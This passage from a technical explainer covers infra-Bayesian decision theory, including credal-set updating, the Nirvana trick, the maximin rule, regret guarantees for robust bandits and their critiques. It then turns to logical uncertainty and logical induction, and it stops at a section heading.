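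The scales matter when the members disagree about how likely the evidence was. Suppose one distribution gave it a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, and the excluded branches have a utility of 0.5 under both. The offsets are then 0.25 and 0.495. The lower expectation is 0.495 for an action with utility 1 under the first distribution and 0 under the second, and 0.25 for the opposite action. The agent therefore favours the distribution that predicted the evidence better, whereas updating each distribution separately would have tied the two actions.

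The same method updates a prior over many infradistributions. It multiplies each infradistribution's weight by its gap from the second step, which plays the role of P(e) in Bayes' rule, and then rescales the weights to add up to one. If the worst case under an infradistribution is equally bad whatever reward the agent gets from then on, its gap is zero and so is its new weight.

This consistency has a drawback, which Kosoy acknowledged to Filan: the update depends on the agent's rewards and on what it would have done had events gone differently. Unlike ordinary Bayesians, two infra-Bayesians with the same prior and evidence may therefore reach different posteriors if their goals differ, so the updated world model partly reflects the agent's goals.

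### Worlds that respond to a policy

In some environments, outcomes depend on what an agent would do as well as on what it does. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone. In Aryal and colleagues' version, an open box contains $1 and the closed box contains $10 or nothing. Taking both boxes yields $1 more than taking only the closed one, whatever it contains, but agents that take both usually find the closed box empty.

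An ordinary hypothesis in reinforcement learning cannot represent an environment that depends on the agent's policy, because it lets the next observation depend only on past actions and observations. Diffractor and Vanessa get around this restriction with what they call the Nirvana trick. They replace the policy-dependent environment with a set of environments, each with a fixed prediction of the agent's policy built in. If the agent ever acts against the prediction, it receives an infinite reward.

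| | World that predicts one box | World that predicts both | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | infinite | 10 |
| Take both | infinite | 1 | 1 |

A false prediction is never the worst case, so the agent plans as if the predictor will be right and takes one box. Without the infinite entries, the lower expectations would be 0 for taking one box and 1 for taking both, so it would take both. The agent never sees an accurate predictor fail, so its experience never contradicts the strange assumption of infinite reward. Kosoy and Appel later replaced the infinite reward with an empty set of distributions, which represents an impossible event. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the method no longer needs a special rule.

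The offset and the trick work together in another puzzle, counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays $1 million, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on heads. After seeing heads, a Bayesian who updates in the usual way refuses, because paying only loses $100. For the infra-Bayesian, the world where Omega predicts payment has a scale of 0.5 and an offset of $500,000, so paying is worth $499,950 there. Refusing is worth 0 in the world where Omega predicts refusal. The cases where the choice and the prediction don't match have infinite value, so they are never the worst case, and the agent pays.

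The trick fails when nothing ever tests the prediction. Suppose the closed box is transparent, and the predictor fills it only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves the box empty, and the agent never gets to prove it wrong. The worst case is then $1 whatever the agent would have done with a full box, so the maximin rule gives it no reason to leave the $1 behind. Kosoy calls the missing condition pseudocausality, which requires that outcomes not depend on the agent's choices in situations that have probability zero. If the predictor sometimes fills the box at random, there is some chance of testing the prediction, and the trick works again. Kosoy described this repair to Filan as a little hacky.

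Aryal and colleagues also ran an agent on Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly both above and below that threshold. But the programmers had supplied the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the dependence on the policy, so the test did not show that an agent could learn that it faces a predictor. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022) covers an extension meant for agents that must reason about themselves as part of a physical world.

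### Is the maximin rule too pessimistic?

Defenders of infra-Bayesianism argue that planning for the worst case can be useful even though a meteor may be about to hit the agent, because the agent takes the worst case only within each hypothesis and averages across hypotheses. Suppose it gives 95 per cent of its weight to an ordinary game, in which one move is worth 0.6 and another 0.4, and 5 per cent to a hypothesis under which anything might happen. Both moves have a worst-case value of 0 under the second hypothesis, so their overall values are 0.57 and 0.38, and the agent still chooses the first move.

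Even if a meteor is coming, however, an agent may still value saying goodbye to its friends. If the meteor has a weight of 5% and goodbyes are worth 0.1 in that case, they add 0.005 to the overall value. The agent then says them only if doing so lowers its value in the ordinary game by less than about 0.0053. But if the agent puts the meteor and the ordinary game in one set, with no weights, it may accept a much lower value in the ordinary game for a slightly higher one in the meteor case. Its caution depends on which uncertainties its designer expressed as weights and which as sets.

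Aryal and colleagues give an example with two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities may change at every step. The agent plans for the worst case, in which the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4, so it always plays the second machine and would not switch even if the first kept paying out more often. They defend this behaviour by arguing that an adversary could make the first machine look attractive and then lower its payout probability.

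The agent would behave the same way if the probabilities were fixed for the whole game. When they are 0.3 for the first machine and 0.4 for the second, no policy can average more than 0.4, and each try of the first machine lowers the expected total reward by 0.1. An agent with this single set therefore never has a reason to explore. To learn, it needs several weighted sets. If the first machine is reliably better under one of them, testing that machine may be worth the lost reward.

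Misplaced caution can greatly increase regret. In another test by Aryal and colleagues, 99 per cent of worlds were safe and the rest contained a trap. The infra-Bayesian agent guarded against the trap throughout, without weighing the two possibilities by how likely they were. Its median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior.

Kosoy defends the maximin rule because it provides a performance guarantee. If the agent can learn its hypotheses and the true world belongs to one of the sets, the agent eventually does at least as well as that set's worst case allows. Planning for the best case gives no comparable guarantee. Minimizing the largest possible regret is an alternative, and is often less pessimistic. Kosoy says it reduces to the maximin rule if hypotheses may depend on the agent's goals. This answers a mathematical objection, but a designer still has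 to choose which guarantee to aim for.

### Who chooses the set?

The set of all possible worlds always contains the true one, but its worst case is so bad that it guarantees almost nothing. Smaller sets give stronger guarantees but are more likely to leave out the true world. If the true world is outside every set, the guarantee no longer holds, as happens with a Bayesian agent whose model is misspecified.

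Data can sometimes determine the boundaries of the set. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) argues that a learner can infer a credal set from a finite number of training sets from different sources, and derives bounds on the error of the resulting models. This would suit a medical system with records from many hospitals, but it is less useful to Emmy, the embedded agent, who has one history and may face a future unlike any part of it.

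Kosoy has suggested starting with a prior that favours simple hypotheses. Most of these are too hard to compute, so each would be replaced with a manageable set of probability distributions that contains it. The agent would then find regularities such as the even zeros without modelling everything else. But someone must still choose the prior and decide which details to drop, so the problem of choosing a universal machine remains.

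### A logic of credal sets

Kosoy has also proposed infra-Bayesian logic, a formal language for writing such hypotheses. When credal sets represent claims, the intersection of two sets represents "both", and their convex hull, the smallest convex set containing them, represents "either". This language includes ordinary logic. A statement that the outcome lies in some group corresponds to the set of all distributions that make the statement certain, and for such sets the two operations behave like the usual "and" and "or".

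Other credal sets obey different rules. For a coin, let A be the claim that heads has probability 1/2, B that it has probability 0, and C that it has probability 1. "B or C" allows every probability from 0 to 1, so "A and (B or C)" is A. But "A and B" and "A and C" are both impossible, so "(A and B) or (A and C)" is impossible too. In ordinary logic the two expressions would be equivalent.

Kosoy told Filan that the language can also express "for all" and "there exists", and that an agent could use it to build its hypotheses. Giving shorter expressions more weight would produce a counterpart of Solomonoff's prior, and perhaps a bounded counterpart of AIXI. She hoped that reasoning in this logic would be easier than in classical logic under some assumptions, but had no proof in 2021. The assumptions would have to restrict the language considerably, because if it can express every ordinary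 statement about yes-or-no variables, deciding whether a combination of claims is possible is already NP-hard.

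## What infra-Bayesian learners are proved to achieve

The main argument for planning around the worst case is that if an agent can learn its hypotheses and one of them is true, it will eventually do at least as well as that hypothesis guarantees. Between 2024 and 2026 Vanessa Kosoy, working first alone and then with Alexander Appel and Vinayak Pathak, proved versions of this claim that include a rate of learning. One version also bounds the computing time. Other researchers have since built a small infra-Bayesian agent, and critics have asked how much the guarantees are worth.

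### A game against a constrained adversary

The proofs concern a repeated game called a robust bandit, in which each action open to the learner is called an arm. In the version used in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026), an adversary first picks a true hypothesis from a class. The learner knows the class but not which hypothesis the adversary picked. The hypothesis gives each arm a credal set of distributions over outcomes. Each round then has four steps.

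1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. The adversary picks any distribution from the credal set for x.
3. Chance draws an outcome y from that distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives the reward r(x, y), where r is a function it knows.

The adversary can choose differently every round and can react to everything that has happened. The value of an arm is its lower expectation under the true hypothesis, and V* is the value of the best arm. Over T rounds,

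regret = T × V* − expected total reward

Suppose the true hypothesis is that one slot machine pays one point at least 30 per cent of the time and another at least 40 per cent. V* is then 0.4, and the benchmark for 1,000 rounds is 400 points. If the first machine actually pays 70 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent, a learner that always plays the second has no regret, although it could have earned 300 points more.

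Adding a sharper hypothesis to the class would raise the benchmark. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out that several hypotheses can be true at once, so a learner with low regret on all of them must earn about as much as the most favourable true one guarantees. If the class also includes "the first machine pays at least 65 per cent of the time", and this is true, the learner must end up earning nearly 0.65 a round.

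These guarantees still assume a weak form of realizability, because the class must contain some true partial description, and a vague one guarantees little. One reason to accept this modest benchmark is that a stricter one can be impossible to meet. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of multi-step episodic environments in which any learner's regret against the best choice in hindsight grows exponentially with the number of steps per episode.

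### Setting the traffic lights

Kosoy (2024) proved the first of the three sets of results in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*. Her main example is a city that resets its traffic lights every day. One road runs from a residential area to the beach, another from the same area to a cinema, and a third crosses both. The average number of trips on the third road is fixed but unknown, and so is the average total of beach and cinema trips. The hypotheses do not specify the split between beach and cinema trips, because it depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves.

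Suppose 600 drivers leave the residential area, 400 use the third road, and each set of lights repeats every 60 seconds. If every light is red for 30 seconds, a driver has an even chance of meeting a red light and waits 15 seconds on average when that happens, so the average wait per crossing is 7.5 seconds. The total wait is 600 × 7.5 + 400 × 15 = 10,500 seconds, however many drivers choose the beach. If the beach road's light is red for only 20 seconds and the cinema road's for 40, the total is 8,667 seconds when everyone goes to the beach and 14,667 when everyone goes to the cinema. The second setting is better when everyone goes to the beach, but its worst case is worse than the first setting's.

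The learner has to discover the two averages, and it loses points for the mistakes it makes along the way. Kosoy's algorithm has regret that grows no faster than √T, up to constants and logarithmic factors. If the regret were exactly √T points, it would be 100 points after 10,000 days, or 0.01 a day, and half that daily average after 40,000 days. One of the constants becomes large when a hypothesis only just touches the edge of the range of possible outcomes, because a small error in the hypothesis then greatly changes what the adversary can do. In some problems where the best arm is clearly better than the rest, regret grows only logarithmically.

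The theorem requires each hypothesis to consist of equations about the average outcome, such as "beach and cinema trips together average 600". Kosoy notes that hypotheses stated as inequalities often do badly. An example with many arms suggests why. Arms and hypotheses are both directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each hypothesis states that an arm's average reward equals the cosine of the angle between the arm and the hypothesis. The learner can find the true direction by trying 100 suitable arms often enough to average out the noise.

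If "equals" is replaced with "is at least", the adversary can give an average reward of 1/2 on every arm that is 60 degrees or more from the true direction. Each arm the learner tries then rules out only the directions within 60 degrees of it, about one in 20 million of all directions. If the true direction is random, the learner has at most about a 5 per cent chance of finding a better arm in a million rounds. Until it does, it loses half a point a round, because the arm pointing in the true direction guarantees 1. This problem doesn't arise with the two slot machines, although their hypotheses are also inequalities, because the learner can try both.

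### Which classes can an agent learn?

Appel and Kosoy look for a general test of whether a class of partial descriptions is learnable. They adapt the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary hypotheses. The learner keeps an estimate of how the world responds to each action. If a hypothesis clearly conflicts with the estimate, the learner's actions will soon provide evidence about which is right. The learner could do badly if a hypothesis resembles the estimate but implies that much more reward is available than the learner is getting. The coefficient is the largest such shortfall in reward when the learner chooses its actions as well as possible.

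With credal sets, resemblance works in one direction only. An estimate that a coin is fair is compatible with the hypothesis that the chance of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.7, but a coin that satisfies the hypothesis need not be fair. Appel and Kosoy therefore define an asymmetric distance from a set Ψ to a set Φ:

D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of [min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν)]

Here D(μ, ν) is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The distance from the fair coin to the interval is 0, but the distance from the interval to the fair coin is 0.145, the Hellinger distance between a 0.7 and a 0.5 chance of heads.

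Two slot machines are enough to see how a regret bound follows.

1. Suppose the learner estimates that each machine pays half the time. One hypothesis is that the first machine pays with a probability of at least 1/2 + δ, with no claim about the second. The other hypothesis swaps the machines.
2. If the learner plays both machines equally often, the average squared distance from its estimate to either hypothesis is about δ²/4 when δ is small.
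3. Count a hypothesis as resembling the estimate if this average is at most ε². Then δ is at most 2ε, and the learner falls short of what the hypothesis promises by at most 2ε a round.
4. Appel and Kosoy prove that total regret is at most about 2T times the coefficient, plus a term for over-optimistic estimates. They set ε² to the total estimation error divided by T. For a finite class that error grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, so ε shrinks like 1/√T and the first term grows like √T.

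The real definition replaces the sharp cut-off in the third step with a gradual one. If the coefficient shrank only like √ε, the same calculation would give an upper bound on regret of about T^(3/4), but the lower bound is only about √T, so the two bounds don't match. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no learner can keep its regret below T^c for any fixed c < 1.

Infra-Bayesian hypotheses also create an estimation problem that ordinary hypotheses do not. Suppose a learner has the true hypothesis that a machine pays at least 0.7 on average. If the machine actually pays 0.8 and the learner keeps estimating 0.9, the estimate never conflicts with the hypothesis, yet the learner overvalues the machine forever. Appel and Kosoy's estimator works like a prediction market and prevents this by including a trader that profits whenever the estimates are too high.

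They apply the theory to environments with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, in which the adversary picks the distribution of the next state from a set. The best earlier bound on regret over T episodes was

H² × (S × A × T²)^(1/3)

and theirs is

H × √(S³ × A × T)

both up to constants and logarithmic factors. The extra H in the earlier bound comes from a looser limit on rewards, so it is fair to ignore it. The new bound grows more slowly with T but faster with the number of states. With 10 states and four actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, it becomes the smaller of the two only after 40 million episodes. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time one could achieve the same growth in T.

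### An ellipsoid of possible outcomes

Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient learner for a special case in which the arms fill a ball of any dimension, the outcomes fill another ball, and the reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations connecting the arm to the average outcome. The solutions form a flat subspace, and the learner needs to find the parts of it that the adversary uses. The simpler of their two algorithms keeps an ellipsoid containing the combinations of arm and average outcome that it treats as possible.

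1. Start with a tiny ellipsoid, so that almost nothing counts as possible.
2. If the ellipsoid contains no outcome at all for some arm, choose that arm. Otherwise, find the worst outcome in the ellipsoid for each arm and choose the arm whose worst outcome is best.
3. Play the chosen arm n times and average the outcomes.
4. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, stretch the ellipsoid to include it. Then return to the second step.

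An ellipsoid that is too small leaves out bad outcomes, so the learner overestimates how well its arms will do. If the chosen arm does noticeably worse than predicted, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid. Each enlargement multiplies the volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of enlargements grows only logarithmically in n.

The learner may lose about n points in a block of n rounds that ends in a surprise. It loses about √n points in any other block, because of the noise in an average of n outcomes. T rounds contain about T/n blocks, so the total regret is about n + T/√n, ignoring logarithms. For a million rounds, the best choice is n = 10,000, which makes each term 10,000. In general, with the best choice of n, the regret grows like T^(2/3).

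The second algorithm checks the running average after every round instead of waiting for the end of a block, and moves on as soon as the average conflicts strongly enough with the ellipsoid. This reduces the growth to √T, or 1,000 for a million rounds before constants and logarithms. Kosoy and Pathak report that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement when they gave it their notes. No algorithm can do better except in the logarithmic factors, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, for which √T is a known lower bound.

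Choosing the arm takes the most computation, because the learner must maximize a quantity that is itself a minimum. Kosoy and Pathak use duality, a standard technique, to rewrite the inner minimum as a maximum over extra variables. This leaves a single maximization with a few quadratic constraints, which an algorithm by Daniel Bienstock solves to any required precision in polynomial time.

They call a learner efficient only if its regret stays below T raised to a fixed power less than 1. Without this condition, any slow learner could count as efficient by delaying its calculations until enough rounds had passed for its running time to be polynomial in T, and its average regret would still eventually shrink to zero.

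### Three changes that make the problem hard

Small changes to this special case make the problem NP-hard. One is to let the outcomes fill a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list of possibilities (a triangle when there are three), instead of a ball. The simplex case covers an agent that sees one of finitely many observations each round and has hypotheses about their probabilities, which is more natural for most agents than a ball of outcomes.

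The problem also becomes hard if the arms fill a general flat-sided shape, or if the equations contain products of three quantities instead of the two in Kosoy's original class. It stays easy if the arms fill a simplex and the outcomes still fill a ball, because the learner needs to consider only the simplex's corners and can use a standard bandit algorithm on them.

In the hard cases, finding the best arm is NP-hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard, so a fast planner would not be enough to make learning easy. NP-hardness describes the worst instances, and many practical ones may be manageable. But the polynomial-time guarantee covers a narrow class, and Emmy, the embedded agent, has no reason to think her world belongs to it.

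### The first implementation

Proving these theorems did not require running the algorithms they describe. Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no lasting state. It stores only the corner points of its infradistribution, which are enough to compute any lower expectation. The update rule maps straight lines to straight lines, so it never creates new corners. As a check, the team gave the agent a single distribution instead of a set, and it matched an ordinary Bayesian agent exactly in four bandit problems.

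The most informative experiment has two arms, one that pays a point 70 per cent of the time and one that pays a point 30 per cent of the time, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is which, but it holds the safe and risky worlds in a set without assigning them probabilities. The Bayesian agents give the risky world a prior probability, and "greedy" means that they always choose the arm that currently looks best.

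| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 |

Judging by the figures, each pull of the trapped arm lost 9.6 points on average, so the two careful agents typically pulled it once and the misled Bayesian 63 or 64 times. A Bayesian that explored by acting on randomly drawn hypotheses did little better with the same bad prior, at 595.2. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore has a large advantage over a Bayesian that mistook a 99 per cent risk for a 1 per cent risk, but none over a Bayesian with the right prior. In the mostly safe worlds, it gives up 0.4 points in almost every round.

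Regret in this table is the loss compared with an agent that knows the true world. The theorems instead compare the agent with the best reward it can guarantee without knowing whether the world is risky, which is 0.3 points a round from the lower-reward arm. By that measure, the cautious agent has no regret in the safe worlds, although its median regret in the table is 39.6. So an agent can fully satisfy an infra-Bayesian guarantee and still miss more than half of the available reward.

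The team's other tests show less about learning. In the slot-machine test described earlier, they compared the agent with Bayesians that were certain of one extreme case, and they acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would have chosen the same machine as the infra-Bayesian. The Newcomb test, in which the agent switched to one box at 55 per cent accuracy, involved no learning. Aryal and colleagues also state that their agent's regret is still linear, meaning it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and that they have tried only small sets of hypotheses. The agent doesn't use the algorithms from the √T theorems, so its results don't test those theorems.

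### A near miss that helps

David Matolcsi's essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) examines what low regret ensures when no hypothesis fully describes the world. He judges the general guarantees "pretty weak" but better than the Bayesian ones, and gives an example of each.

The improvement concerns a flaw described earlier. A Bayesian with low regret on finite-state hypotheses may still take a pointless action that loses 1 point when the observations are 1 only at positions not divisible by a square greater than 1. Matolcsi adds a loss of 10 points for each 1 that the agent observes.

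An infra-Bayesian agent can have the finite-state hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth observation is 0, with the rest open. Under this hypothesis, the worst case for a sensible agent is a 1 at every remaining position, which is two-thirds of them, so it loses 6.67 points a round. Against the flawed policy, the adversary can do more damage by producing the square-free pattern, which has a 1 about 60.8 per cent of the time. The agent then loses 6.08 points a round from the observations and 1 from its own action, or 7.08 in total. The flaw therefore loses the agent at least 0.41 points a round under this hypothesis, so a learner with low regret cannot have it. The hypothesis only has to describe the sequence closely enough that the adversary gains by exploiting the flaw.

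If it is not close enough, the flaw remains. For example, an agent with only bandit hypotheses might respond to 010101 with the pointless action. An adversary with enough control to produce that pattern could instead show a 1 every time and make the agent lose 10 points a round, whereas the agent loses only 6 from the pattern and the pointless action together. The flaw therefore never affects the worst case, and an agent that has it can still satisfy the regret bound.

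### Touching the hot stove

Matolcsi illustrates this weakness with an example. An agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. It has no theory of the weather or of the coins in its pocket, so it expects the worst from both. One day the rain stops and it finds a coin. Its hypotheses can't explain this good luck, and its guarantee no longer rules out touching the stove.

Suppose the agent's only true hypothesis allows for a loss of up to 10 points a day from the part of the world it leaves unexplained, here the weather, and that a burn loses the agent 1 point. If the weather turns out to do no harm, an agent that burns itself every day loses 1 point a day, while the benchmark allows for 10. Its regret is negative, so it satisfies the bound. Because the bound limits only the total loss, an agent can satisfy it despite avoidable losses when the weather is better than the worst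 case.

Kosoy objected, in the comments on the essay, that the agent touches the stove because it is exploring, as early chemists did when they mixed substances with no obvious use. Matolcsi answered that his agent had finished exploring the stove and that a change in the weather was an odd reason to lose the guarantee. Kosoy then agreed that the regret bound does not rule out the behaviour, but argued that natural algorithms would avoid it. Such algorithms pick a plausible hypothesis and follow the best policy under it, so they would touch the stove only if doing so were part of the best policy under some plausible hypothesis.

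She also looked for a stronger requirement that would rule out the behaviour. She proposed that the agent should converge to a policy that stays optimal when a little noise disturbs the true hypothesis, but withdrew this after noticing that a vague hypothesis and a more detailed one can both be true while no single policy is optimal for both. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, since it can never exclude that doing so helps in some hidden way.

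This is a reasonable defence of occasional exploration, but it doesn't answer the objection that the guarantee allows the agent in the example to burn itself every day. An ordinary Bayesian agent has no better protection when the world it is in falls outside its hypothesis class.

One proposed repair is to add hypotheses that limit bad luck, such as "everything unrelated to the stove loses the agent at most c points a day on average". If one of these hypotheses accounts for how well the weather turns out, the agent has no unexplained good luck to waste. Matolcsi's difficulty is in defining "average". A limit over a fixed period, such as at least 35 good observations in every 100, fails in a world where good and bad spells keep getting longer. A limit over the agent's whole life would make the hypothesis depend on how long the agent lives. Allowing such hypotheses could also allow one in which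 the stove burns for half of the agent's life and then turns things to gold, which the agent could test only by spending half its life touching the stove.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

In learning theory, a trap is an action with irreversible consequences. Matolcsi's example has two possible worlds. In one, a first move to the left leads to the best possible outcome forever and a first move to the right leads to the worst. In the other, the outcomes are swapped. No policy has low regret in both worlds, because the agent learns which world it is in only after making a move it can't undo.

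Neither Bayesian nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of how to handle traps, and Matolcsi treats them as a separate problem that infra-Bayesianism does not try to solve. The theorems assume there are none. In a robust bandit, the same arms are available every round with the same guaranteed values, and in Appel and Kosoy's model, the environment resets after each episode. A more general result by Kosoy, which the essay reports without a rate, covers environments with finitely many states if the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever the adversary does. The "trap" in Aryal and colleagues' experiment isn't a trap in this sense, because an agent that loses 1,000 points can keep playing.

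In the robust bandit, an agent can also suffer permanent losses that regret does not count. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, suppose the opponent cooperates until the agent first defects, and then defects forever. If the agent's hypothesis leaves the opponent's behaviour open, it can guarantee at most 1 point a round, by defecting. An agent that defects at once has no regret, yet it permanently gives up the 3 points a round from mutual cooperation. To avoid this, it would need a hypothesis about how the opponent reacts over time, which a set of distributions attached to each single move cannot express.

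### Is there a rich class that an agent can learn?

All these guarantees improve if the agent has more detailed hypotheses, so their value depends largely on whether some hypothesis class is both detailed enough to be useful and small enough to learn. Matolcsi doubts that theory can settle what a realistic class would contain. He explains his wider doubts about the programme in a less technical essay, *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* (28 February 2023).

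Kosoy thinks it is natural to assume that such a class exists. Her first reason is that a version of Solomonoff's prior with limited computing time almost works, and fails only because some computational problems are too hard. Her second is that deep learning succeeds in many different fields despite being fairly simple, and the mathematical explanation probably involves a prior that is both rich and tractable.

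The success of deep learning is some evidence that the world has structure which simple algorithms can exploit, but it does not identify that structure or provide a worst-case guarantee. In Kosoy and Pathak's later results, replacing a ball with a simplex is enough to lose tractability. These results don't refute Kosoy's assumption, because a useful class might have quite different structure from the ones she and Pathak studied. But apart from problems that reduce to choosing among finitely many arms, they give a polynomial-time learner only for the linear case in which the sets of arms and outcomes are balls.

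## Uncertainty about mathematical facts and logical induction

In Kosoy and Pathak's hard cases, the agent cannot work out the best action even when it knows the true hypothesis. Its uncertainty is about a mathematical fact, which ordinary probability theory cannot represent because it requires logical omniscience. The most developed attempt to represent this kind of uncertainty is logical induction, which treats probabilities as prices that traders may bet against.

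### A digit of pi

Suppose a machine prints 1 if the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is a 7, and 0 otherwise. Someone who has read the program but not run it might think it 10 per cent likely to print 1. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows in three steps that the rules of probability forbid this seemingly sensible estimate.

1. If A implies B, then A cannot be more probable than B, because B holds whenever A does.
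2. Suppose the digit is in fact a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because a statement that is provable outright follows from anything.
3. The person must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applied to "the digit is not a 7" forces the probability of a 7 to 0. The only permitted probabilities are 0 and 1, and logical omniscience requires the person to know which is right without calculating. The same requirement applies to every statement that anyone could prove or refute.

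The usual defence of the rules, that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, doesn't help. A bookmaker who has looked up the digit can guarantee a profit from anyone who offers bets on it at 10 per cent, so by the Dutch book standard people are irrational just because they haven't calculated it.

The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker standard of consistency for limited reasoners. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested that an implication should constrain a person's probabilities only once the person has established it. Hacking's rule permits a probability of 10 per cent for the digit, but also 99 per cent, so it doesn't determine which probability is reasonable before the person has a proof.

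In 1983, Daniel Garber approached the problem through a case from the history of science. Astronomers had known for more than half a century that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain. When Einstein's general relativity explained the drift, physicists counted the drift as strong evidence for the theory. A standard Bayesian cannot count it as evidence, because a fact that already has probability one cannot change the probability of any hypothesis. Garber answered that physicists had learned a new fact, that the theory implies the drift. An agent that can be uncertain about implications can treat the discovery of one as evidence. The philosopher Ellery Eells later found flaws in the arguments of both Hacking and Garber.

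### How hard coherent probabilities are to compute

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that probabilities obeying the ordinary rules can be computed or approximated only to a very limited extent. The result concerns probabilities for statements in the language of arithmetic, which can describe what any computer program does.

In a 1982 framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, every true statement of arithmetic has probability one. No formula of arithmetic can define these probabilities, although formulas can define many things that no computer can calculate. The proof uses Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truths. If a formula defined the probabilities, Kurt Gödel's method of self-reference would give a statement L that is true exactly when its probability is not one. If L were true, its probability would be one, which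 would make it false. If L were false, its probability would be zero, which would make it true.

Gaifman and Snir knew of this difficulty and required only that the probabilities of simple empirical statements be definable. Mercier and colleagues object that this discards the mathematical statements, which were the reason for using a rich language.

They trace the trouble to Gaifman's condition, which sets the probability of "every number has property F" equal to the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers all have it. Suppose an assignment meets this condition and gives probability one to whatever is provable. Let F be a property that a program can check, and suppose that every number has it. Running the check proves each case, so the first n cases together have probability one for every n. Gaifman's condition then gives the general statement probability one, even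 if nobody can prove it. Repeating the argument for more complicated statements gives probability one to every truth of arithmetic, and Tarski's theorem applies again.

The task becomes easier when Mercier and colleagues drop the condition and require only that the probabilities respect what is provable in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Theorems must have probability one, and if the axioms show two statements to be incompatible, the probability that either holds must be the sum of their probabilities. To define such an assignment, we go through a list of all statements and accept each one unless the axioms and our earlier choices refute it, in which case we accept its negation. Every accepted statement gets probability one. A program can approximate this by accepting statements provisionally and revising its choices whenever it finds a refutation, so the assignment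 is limit-computable. Averaging several such assignments gives probabilities between zero and one.

Nothing easier than limit-computable is possible. The proof has two steps.

1. Suppose a program could compute the probabilities to any accuracy. Go through the list of statements and choose either each statement or its negation, keeping the joint probability of all the choices above zero. At least one option always works, and a close enough estimate eventually reveals it. The result is a consistent, computable list of answers to every question in arithmetic.
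2. Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out such a list. To see why, write a program q that checks whether the list contains "q prints 0". If it does, q prints 1, and if it does not, q prints 0. Peano arithmetic can prove what q prints, because a record of the run is a proof, so the list contradicts the axioms.

Approximating the probabilities from below would not avoid this. The probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, so lower bounds that converge to both would let us compute each to any accuracy.

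Mercier and colleagues consider a limit-computable probability useless to finite beings, because nobody can tell how far the current estimate is from the limit. Statisticians also rely on results about very large samples, but they usually know how fast their estimates improve. The paper leaves open how to define a computable probability that learns logical facts over time. Logical induction, published ten years earlier, is one answer. It replaces the single coherent probability assignment with a sequence of incoherent ones that improve.

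### Theorems, prices and traders

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a theorem prover that adds to a finite list of theorems each day. In their standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Each day, a reasoner sets a price between zero and one dollar for every sentence in the language. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if it is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75 per cent.

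A trader is a program that outputs a trading rule each day. The rule sets how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, based on prices up to and including that day's. The program's running time on day n must be at most polynomial in n.

Some sentences never receive a proof or a refutation, so a trader's shares may never pay out. The theory therefore values its holdings in every plausible world. A plausible world on day n is an assignment of "true" or "false" to all sentences that agrees with the theorems listed so far and uses "and", "or" and "not" correctly. A trader exploits the market if the set

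{value of its holdings after day n in world W : n is any day, W is plausible on day n}

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks a fixed sum and can make unlimited gains. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

This requirement is weaker than the one in the Dutch book argument. The bookmaker who has looked up one digit of pi can still make a profit, but not an unlimited one.

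### A trader who knows nothing about pi

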